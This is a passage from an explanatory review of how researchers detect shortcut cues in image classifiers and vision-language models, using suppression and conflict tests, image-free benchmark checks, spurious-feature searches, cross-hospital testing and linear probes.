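Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one kind of feature in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. They use two transformations for each feature:

- **Shape:** Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them. Patch rotation leaves the squares in place but turns them.
- **Texture:** Bilateral filtering averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Gaussian blur smooths everything.
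- **Colour:** Greyscale conversion removes colour. Channel shuffling swaps the red, green and blue values.

The size of the grid determines what kind of shape is lost. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the outline of a dog but can leave its whole face in one square, so Burgert and colleagues call this global shape suppression. A 6 × 6 grid also cuts through the face, and they call this local shape suppression.

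They used four measurements to check the shape and texture transformations on 800 ImageNet images. Two estimate how much texture remains, using the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail. The other two estimate how much shape remains by comparing edges with those in the original. On a scale where the original image scores 1, bilateral filtering left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Gaussian blur removed more of both, leaving 0.35 of the texture and 0.66 of the shape. Patch shuffling with a 6 × 6 grid left only 0.18 of the shape and, by these measures, all of the texture. But the texture scores are capped at 1, so they don't capture any false texture added by the new edges between squares.

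For the human comparison, 20 people viewed images from the same 16 categories as the original conflict test. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each observer kept.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
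| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| MobileNetV3 (small convolutional network) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

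A network that relied mainly on texture should do well on shuffled images, where most of the texture is intact. The standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy on them, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the texture hypothesis. It is harder to conclude that local shape matters more than texture, because shuffling removed about 80% of the measured shape, while filtering removed only about half of the measured texture.

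The original ResNet-50 result doesn't hold for all networks. Under local shape suppression, a better training recipe raised the same architecture's score from 28% to 62%, and CLIP matched people. The scores also depend somewhat on the scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Counting the network's top answer instead raises the standard ResNet-50's score from 28% to 36%.

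### Unfamiliar images

A shuffled photograph is missing its shapes, but it also looks unlike anything the network has seen before. Results on silhouettes and line drawings were hard to interpret for the same reason. As a control to see how much of the drop in performance came from the visible seams between squares, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the original and left everything else in place.

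With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone cut the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, and full shuffling cut it to 7%. The ResNet-50 with modern training scored 55% with the seams and 34% with shuffling, so the seams could account for more than half of its loss. ConvNeXt V2 scored 91% with the seams and 35% with shuffling. Shuffling therefore lowers scores more than the seams alone do, but part of the measured "reliance on local shape" is sensitivity to grid lines, and that part varies in size between networks.

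Familiarity with altered images can also make a network look better than it should. Modern training often includes images with pieces cut out or pasted in, which resemble shuffled images. The newer networks may perform well on shuffled images partly because they were trained on similar ones. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that no filter removes a feature completely. Kim and colleagues object that the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

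### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

Suppression doesn't require conflict images, so researchers can apply it to almost any dataset. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard ResNet-50 kept on average 24% of its accuracy under local shape suppression and 62% under texture suppression. The texture figure is well below the 80% for 16 broad categories, perhaps because distinguishing similar dog breeds requires finer detail. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The network depended unusually little on local shape for classes with distinctive repeated patterns, such as zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls.

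Burgert and colleagues then compared ResNet-50s on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. On photographs, breaking up local shape hurt performance the most. The medical models depended more on colour, but this varied between datasets. Texture also mattered for tissue and blood cells, and removing colour could not affect results on chest X-rays, which have none. The models for aerial images relied most on texture.

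These differences make sense because texture and colour can be task-relevant. Farmland and housing differ more in surface pattern than in outline, and doctors use colour to judge skin lesions and stained tissue.

### Why conflict and suppression can disagree

Suppose a network gives a class two points for a matching shape and three for a matching texture, and picks the class with the most points. An ordinary image of a cat gives "cat" five points. If we remove either the shape or the texture, "cat" still has more points than any other class, so the network loses no accuracy. But if we give the cat elephant skin, "elephant" gets three points and "cat" gets two. The network therefore shows a complete preference for texture in the conflict test, even though the suppression test shows that it can recognize the cat without texture.

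A network may also need a cue that it never follows when cues conflict. Suppose a network follows texture whenever texture and shape disagree, but has to tell wolves from huskies, whose fur looks much the same. It would label an image with a wolf's shape and an elephant's texture as an elephant. But if shape were removed from an ordinary image of a wolf, the network would have to guess between wolf and husky.

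A conflict test therefore measures which cue determines the prediction when two cues disagree, and suppression measures how much the network relies on a cue when the others are still available. ResNet-50 can favour texture in style-transfer images and still lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. Which test is more useful depends on the images the model will encounter. A conflict test is the closer match if a misleading cue may appear, as when someone photographs a cow on a beach, while suppression is closer if a cue may disappear, as when a hospital stops adding watermarks.

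Suppressing one feature at a time can also miss cues that substitute for each other, as backgrounds and neighbouring objects did in UrbanCars. To check for this, Burgert and colleagues suppressed two features at once in photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and almost zero with only colour.

### Seven conflicts for vision-language models

Many current systems are *vision-language models*, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. A user can tell such a model which part of the image to consider, so the cues it relies on may depend on the question. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of these models on seven kinds of conflict between cues.

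In the three spatial conflicts, two objects appear side by side, one above the other, or one partly in front of the other. In the colour conflict, the brightness patterns of three photographs become the red, green and blue parts of one image. The text conflict prints the name of one object over a picture of another. The frequency conflict combines the coarse light and dark areas of one photograph with the fine detail of another. The last conflict treats each image as a sum of waves, and combines the strength of each wave (its amplitude) from one photograph with its position (its phase) from another.

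Every class appears equally often in every role, so a liking for the answer "dog" cannot look like a liking for the left side. The models choose from 16 classes, and the bias towards a cue c is:

Bias(c) = answers naming the object in cue c / answers naming any object in the image

For example, if a model's prediction matches the left object 600 times, the right one 350 times and neither 50 times, its left bias is 600/950, or 63%.

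The researchers also collected 201,600 human answers through mobile apps. They then used an automated search to find the best prompt for directing each of four models to each cue. For each conflict, the table gives the lowest and highest bias towards one cue among the four models. The last column shows how accurately linear probes identified the objects in the conflict at the best layer.

| Cue | People | Models, neutral question | Models, prompted to use the cue | Best probe accuracy |
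|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left object | 51% | 47–72% | 100% | 96–99% |
| Top object | 51% | 35–69% | 100% | 96–99% |
| Printed text | 33% | 7–43% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Background object | 41% | 45–48% | 54–68% | up to 86% |
| Fine detail | 21% | 40–58% | 48–67% | up to 72% |
| Amplitude | 3% | 0–1% | 0–4% | up to 62% |
| Blue channel | 9% | 10–20% | 13–29% | up to 49% |

When asked a neutral question, the models shared few preferences other than phase over amplitude, foreground over background, and green over red over blue. People shared these preferences, though not equally strongly. Model size mattered most for printed text. The smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object over the text in 29.4% of cases, and the largest in 96.5%.

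Prompts gave almost complete control over position and text, but had much less effect on the other cues. Five solved examples worked even worse than instructions. When the examples all rewarded the top object, the model Gemma-4-12B chose the top object only 8.4% of the time, down from 69.1% with no examples. When asked to explain the examples, it often gave the correct rule but did not apply it.

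### Why some prompts fail

The probe results suggest one reason. A vision-language model usually passes an image encoder's representation to a language model, and a prompt can only help the language model choose among the objects it can recover from that representation. Prompting worked for the conflicts where probes recovered both objects almost perfectly, and poorly for the others.

This correlation is loose and covers only seven conflicts. For example, probes could identify foreground and background objects fairly well, yet prompts changed the models' behavior only modestly. Weak probe results can also come from limits of the probe itself. For most conflicts, each probe had 1,200 training images but about a million or more input numbers, which makes it hard to learn a rule that works on new images.

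Two other results support the explanation. When the researchers asked the models for a caption, which doesn't force a choice between objects, the models never mentioned the amplitude object and rarely mentioned all three objects in the colour conflict. The researchers then trained 32 extra inputs for the image encoders of two models, without changing the models themselves. With the extra inputs, both models chose the background object about 97% of the time, and they chose the fine-detail object 87% and 99% of the time, respectively. So the images contained enough information to identify these objects, but prompts alone could not get the models to use it reliably. The extra inputs failed for amplitude and mostly failed for red and blue.

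The study also shows that a measured preference depends strongly on how the images are constructed. The frequency conflict needs a cutoff between coarse and fine. With the cutoff at 5% of the maximum frequency, all four models chose the fine-detail object at least 98.7% of the time. At 30%, they chose the coarse object at least 92.7% of the time. The models differed much only near the chosen cutoff of 15%. Results from a texture-shape conflict also depend on the balance of the two cues, but style transfer has no simple setting for testing how much. People's strong preference for coarse patterns may also arise because fine detail is harder to see on a small phone screen.

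Prompt wording had a smaller effect. Across ten neutral prompts, one model's preference for the pictured object over the text ranged from 68.8% to 99.0%, but no wording reversed any of its preferences.

### Leaving out the image

The most extreme way to suppress a cue is to remove the whole image and ask the question anyway. If a model still answers correctly, the question does not test its vision. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 this way on six sets of questions about images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

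Part of that is luck. A model that guesses on yes/no questions gets 50% right, which is already 62.5% of a normal accuracy of 80%. Burgert and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparison of datasets by setting chance to 0 and normal accuracy to 1:

retained accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_normal − A_chance)

The next table applies this formula to three of the benchmarks and to *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions.

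| Benchmark | Model | With image | Without image | Chance | Retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 57% |
| VMMU (school exams) | Average of several models | 72.7% | 51.5% | 25.9% | 55% |

After the correction, about half of the models' success remains without the image, which is still a lot for tests of visual understanding. Video benchmarks have the same problem. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 57.1% of the questions in the MMVU benchmark without seeing any video.

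Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### How models answer without looking

A model can answer some questions without the image, either from general knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark's questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate the two by comparing a text-only model's scores before and after it trains on some of the benchmark's questions, always testing it on the others. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. The model could learn, for instance, that the answer to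 more than half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably from knowledge it already had.

Such patterns can make a model seem to have learned to see better. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, but also by 18.8 without it. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), many of the scores that held up without images came simply from the model giving the same answer every time, an answer that happened to be common.

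Researchers can remove the questions that models answer correctly without the image, but the result depends on the rule for removing them. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models got right without the image, which removed 74–77% of three benchmarks. That share overstates how many questions can be answered without the image. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right 49% of the time, even if every question required the image. The filter also leaves questions whose text leads the models to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the remaining MicroVQA questions was 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the filtered benchmarks only to compare the models used for the filtering.

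In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method that reduces the effect of lucky guesses. They asked five models each question eight times without the image and removed the question if average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Benchmarks can avoid this problem, though. Six open models scored only 1–9% without images on the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

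Removing the image, as the blind test does, can also give the model an unfamiliar input. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA, a vision-language model, with Vicuna, the language model it was built from, on questions that need no image. LLaVA did consistently worse, so a blind score can understate how well questions can be answered from the text alone. The score also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it simply asked the question. When simply asked the question, models often describe an image that isn't there.

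A model that can answer a question correctly from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. Researchers can test this by keeping the question and replacing the image with one that changes the correct answer.

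## Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

Editing a test image can only show whether a model relies on a cue that researchers already suspect, such as the backgrounds in ImageNet-9. A model trained on ordinary data may rely on a cue nobody has thought of. To find such a cue, researchers search natural images for candidates and then test whether the model uses them.

### Asking people what a network responds to

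Salient ImageNet was an early search for shortcuts that covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It used the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer, whose weighted activations add up to the score for each class. For each class, the researchers took the five neurons that contributed most on average. Five people then judged, mainly from heat maps of where each neuron was active, whether it responded to the object itself (a core feature) or to something else (a spurious feature). By majority vote, they labeled 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs as spurious, and these pairs spanned 357 classes.

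The researchers also added noise to the core or spurious regions of images. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that this test showed no significant difference in classification performance, which left it unclear whether the spurious features did any harm. The result is hard to interpret because the region without noise may be enough for the model to classify the image correctly.

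Neuhaus and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough on its own to trigger the class when the object is absent, as when a network labels a bird feeder "hummingbird".

They searched for combinations of neurons, because the top individual neurons often pick out the same kind of image. For each class, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the representations of the training images vary most. The class score is then a constant plus a contribution from each component:

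score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

For hummingbirds, one component had a high value, α, on images with a bird feeder, which was visible in about 15% of the training images. An algorithm showed what a component responds to by starting from a plain grey image and adjusting the pixels to increase α. If the result looked like a feeder with no bird, and the network classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature was probably harmful. This method requires a network trained to resist tiny pixel changes, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise.

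One person viewed ten components for each class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all, and marked 337 of the 10,000 components as spurious. A second person checked these and kept 322, in 230 classes. That is about 3% of the components, compared with 13% for Salient ImageNet. The two searches used different networks and criteria, so the rates don't show how common shortcuts are.

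Neuhaus and colleagues then searched a collection of 9 million images for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They found 77 that four different networks all labelled "hummingbird", many of them showing red flowers, and 179 that all four labelled "freight car", where the feature was graffiti. Some networks chose the wrong class even when a correct one was available, as with bees on a feeder.

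### Scoring other networks

Neuhaus and colleagues used the results of this search to build Spurious ImageNet, a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They score a network by its *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen image without an object of that class. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

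The network used for the search had an average AUC of 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network, scored 0.803, or 0.910 when pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. That version has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, which may explain part of the improvement.

These scores probably overstate the problem, because a photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified it. They also measure whether a shortcut is enough to produce a prediction, rather than whether the model relies on it.

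### Letting an agent run the experiments

Newer methods use other models to search for shortcuts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduced SAIA, a language model that can write and run code to experiment on a vision model. Given an object, such as a teddy bear, SAIA retrieves the real images with the highest scores and proposes attributes that might explain those scores. It then generates or edits images to test each idea.

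After SAIA chooses a description, a second copy of the language model writes prompts for 20 new images. All contain the object, but only ten have the proposed attribute. If the vision model's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round. In one case, it started with "educational settings" for teddy bears, then found that the highest scores came from images of a child playing with the bear. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

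To check the method, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of known dependency. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector. For example, a "bird on a beach" model returns the normal bird score if the background is a beach and a lower score otherwise. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' responses better with each round of revision, and came close to the accuracy of the true descriptions. They were less accurate for unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when the wearer is a man, perhaps because the agent's guesses were biased toward more typical dependencies.

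By another measure, SAIA's advantage over simpler methods was modest. GPT-4 compared pairs of descriptions with the true one, and for strong dependencies it chose SAIA's over each of three alternatives 59–62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, so an agent built on a current model might do better.

Combinations of attributes were harder. Five models required two attributes together, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. When either attribute was enough, it identified both in one of five models and neither in three. An earlier agent that didn't check its conclusions never found both. Cues that can substitute for each other are therefore a problem for this search, as they are for tests that suppress one feature at a time.

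All 130 models had a dependency, so the benchmark has no negative controls and cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The dependencies were also designed to be easy to put into words, and those of an ordinary network may not be so easy to describe.

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to CLIP and to YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in street scenes. They then checked SAIA's conclusions on real photographs. The table gives average scores for images with and without the attribute. CLIP's scores measure how well an image matches a phrase, so they aren't comparable with YOLOv8's.

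| Model and object | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences all go in the predicted direction, but their size depends heavily on the images. For a fifth object, wine glasses, the difference was 0.06 on generated images and only 0.01 on real ones. The large difference for pedestrians may partly reflect factors other than reliance on crosswalks. Li and colleagues selected real photographs with and without crosswalks instead of editing them, and people away from crosswalks may also be farther from the camera or partly hidden.

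### Searching captions and connections

An approach that takes fewer resources is to compare the images a model ranks highest with the whole collection. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a captioning model to describe every image in a collection and a language model to extract the things mentioned in each caption. It then has the model under test rank the images for a query such as "person". If smiling people are more common among the top images than in the whole collection, the model associates "person" with smiling.

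The captioner makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share a of the images that have it and a share b of those that don't, then:

observed difference = (a − b) × true difference

Suppose 60% of the top images and 40% of all images show a smile, and the captioner mentions a smile in 80% of the images that show one (a = 0.8) and 10% of those that don't (b = 0.1). The captions will then mention a smile for 52% of the top images and 38% of all images. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14 but keeps its sign. The proof assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in both sets. That assumption may fail if the captioner and the model under test have learned the same associations.

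On one collection of faces, the model AIMv2 over-represented smiling people by 12.3 points and Asian women by 18.7. Parent and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second collection, where 14 of 15 associations had the same sign, so the associations don't come only from the choice of photographs. But a feature can be over-represented because it occurs alongside another feature that the model uses, so finding the cause still requires editing the feature.

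*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) instead looks for shortcuts in the connections between features inside a vision transformer. It searches for features that the model uses for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. Without human labelling, it identified graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds, both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. Recovering these known cases is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many of the method's other candidates are correct.

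### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, look for shortcuts in individual images. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image, of which there are 196 here, by a list of numbers called a token. Unlike a convolutional network, it can process the image with a token missing, so researchers don't have to cover the patch with grey or black. Kang and colleagues discard each token in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class changes. They then compare patches inside and outside a box that people have drawn around the object:

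M-TSI = largest change outside the box / largest change inside the box

M-TSI divides the largest change in probability from removing a patch outside the box by the largest change from removing a patch inside it. If the largest change outside is 0.12, from removing part of a watermark, and the largest inside is 0.08, then M-TSI is 1.5. Values above 1 suggest a shortcut. On real images, M-TSI picked out some with watermarks. A second score, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maxima.

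Kang and colleagues tested three transformers with the same architecture on ImageNet, leaving out 11,221 images in which the box covered almost the whole image. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, average M-TSI was 0.64 after ordinary training with labels, compared with 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, two methods that first train without labels. The training method therefore affects which regions matter, even when the models give the same answers.

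Ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars had the highest scores among the correctly classified images, with M-TSI from 2.6 to 5.0. These objects are tiny, and a ball may occupy a single patch, so the network has to use the players or the table. In other images, the box was wrong or left out part of the object. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect an image, but it doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. The method also doesn't account for whether removing a patch raises or lowers the probability.

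A low score doesn't guarantee that the model ignores a cue, either. If water fills the background, removing one patch leaves plenty of water, so the method may miss the cue. Removing the most influential patch changed the probability by only 0.03 to 0.06 on average, whereas removing the top 20 changed it by 0.08 to 0.21.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformers to classify breast masses on mammograms. In some examples with high scores, the important patches lay outside the breast, for instance over fat tissue in the chest. They present these as selected examples and don't report how often this happened.

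### Testing at another hospital

For medical images, researchers often look for shortcuts by testing a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. If the model relied on something specific to the training hospital, its performance should fall.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a classic test of this kind on 158,323 chest X-rays. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the models' AUC on images not used in training.

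| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images but a much lower one on either source alone, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images were. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861. A network can easily learn to distinguish the two sources. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do so correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from both, partly by using the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

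To test whether models use this information, Zech and colleagues created training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

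Two years later, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so anything peculiar to one source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with positive images from published figures and websites and negative images from NIH. Their models did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained on the Valencia images and tested on the first set, even though the Valencia images all came from one region.

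### What a drop in performance can show

A drop in performance at a new hospital shows that the model does not work equally well everywhere, but it doesn't show why. The new hospital may have sicker or older patients, different scanners or different labelling rules. Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on data from a second set of patients at the same institution, collected over a longer period, and its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

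Testing a model at new hospitals can give mixed results. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford labels shared, the convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. For the ten findings used in the Hanoi comparison, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The transformer's results followed the same pattern.

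The models could still have had shortcuts despite the rise. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made many errors, while in Hanoi five radiologists had agreed on each label. Cleaner labels can raise a model's measured performance even if it reads the images no better, and this could hide a loss caused by a shortcut.

The choice of measure matters too. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected only about 1 of 121 cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at NIH. Its AUC for this finding was still 0.83, so it ranked the patients reasonably well. The main problem was its threshold for reporting the finding, which Chapagai and colleagues had tuned on NIH data. A hospital could fix that by choosing a new threshold, without changing what the model relies on.

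To find the cause of a drop in performance, researchers have to rule out other explanations and then change the suspected cue. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive might have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. They then swapped the left/right markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This shows that the models relied on the markers, but not how much of the drop the markers caused.

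Researchers can also check the data for a specific cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks built to detect particular image properties. These networks could tell positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This method can show that a cue is available in a dataset, but it doesn't show whether a given model uses it.

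### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

A model may also rely on a shortcut without losing performance, if the cue predicts the label at both hospitals. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam worked well on both sets of images. A COVID-19 model could therefore use these properties in both places, and they may account for some of the performance that remained on the Valencia images.

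A shared correlation can also help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, give the example of age, since older adults generally have a higher risk of pneumonia. A cue is a problem if it will be missing when doctors need the model.

Chest drains are a clear example of an unplanted shortcut. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays that show the condition also show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network trained on NIH images to detect collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Another group found the same pattern in NIH and Stanford data.

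Testing a model at a second hospital can miss a shortcut that works equally well at both. Suppose a model detects only drains, and at each hospital 60% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, compared with 5% of other patients. The model's AUC is then (0.60 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775 at both hospitals, with no drop to reveal the shortcut. Among patients who have just arrived at the emergency department and don't yet have a drain, its AUC is 0.5. Comparing results on images with and without drains can expose the problem within a single hospital, but only if someone thinks to label the drains.

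## What a frozen representation contains

Once someone has labelled the drains, researchers can also use the labels to test the network's internal representations instead of its answers. They fit a linear probe to see whether a drain can be detected from the network's representation of an X-ray. This requires no edited images or data from a second hospital. However, the probe measures only whether the drain is decodable, and people have often read the result as evidence that the network relies on it.

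### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, researchers run the frozen network on N labelled images and save the representation hᵢ of each image at a chosen layer. The network itself never trained on the labels zᵢ, here "drain" or "no drain". Fitting means choosing the weights W and offsets b that minimise the average penalty:

L(W, b) = −(1/N) Σ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ), with p(z | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The penalty for an image is 0.11 if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if that probability is 0.1. Finally, the researchers measure the probe's accuracy on images they did not use to fit it.

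In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether an accuracy of 87.8% is high or low. We can't tell from the accuracy alone, because if 90% of the X-rays show no drain, a probe that always predicts "no drain" is more accurate.

### Controls

A useful control is an untrained network of the same architecture, whose weights are still random. Random weights scramble an image but don't necessarily destroy the information in it, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from random features. Without this control, researchers may credit training with information that any network of that architecture would preserve.

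A probe can also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this for text in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using representations from the language model ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

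| Representation | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

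The linear probe and the large nonlinear probe score almost the same on the real task, but the nonlinear one is far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changes the comparison between layers. A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained layer, but its selectivity is much higher, probably because words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely on something other than memorised words. The small gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech.

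Limiting the probe's capacity guards against the same error. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12.1. Using fewer training examples or penalizing large weights could also help, but dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, mostly didn't.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to these controls because the control task is too unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. According to Belinkov, the same paper argues for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite, so it questions whether success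 on random labels is due to the probe alone. For shortcuts, a linear probe is usually more relevant, since the last step of most image classifiers is also linear.

The labelled images can cause another error. If most patients with drains are old, a probe for drains may detect age instead. To guard against this, researchers can choose images in which other features vary independently of the one being probed, and test on values of those other features that were missing from training. For example, they might train a probe for colour on circles and squares, then test it on triangles. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that control robots. It calls a property *weakly decodable* if a probe works on data like its training data. The stronger version requires the probe to keep working when someone deliberately changes the inputs that determine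 the property.

### Three stages of a vision-language model

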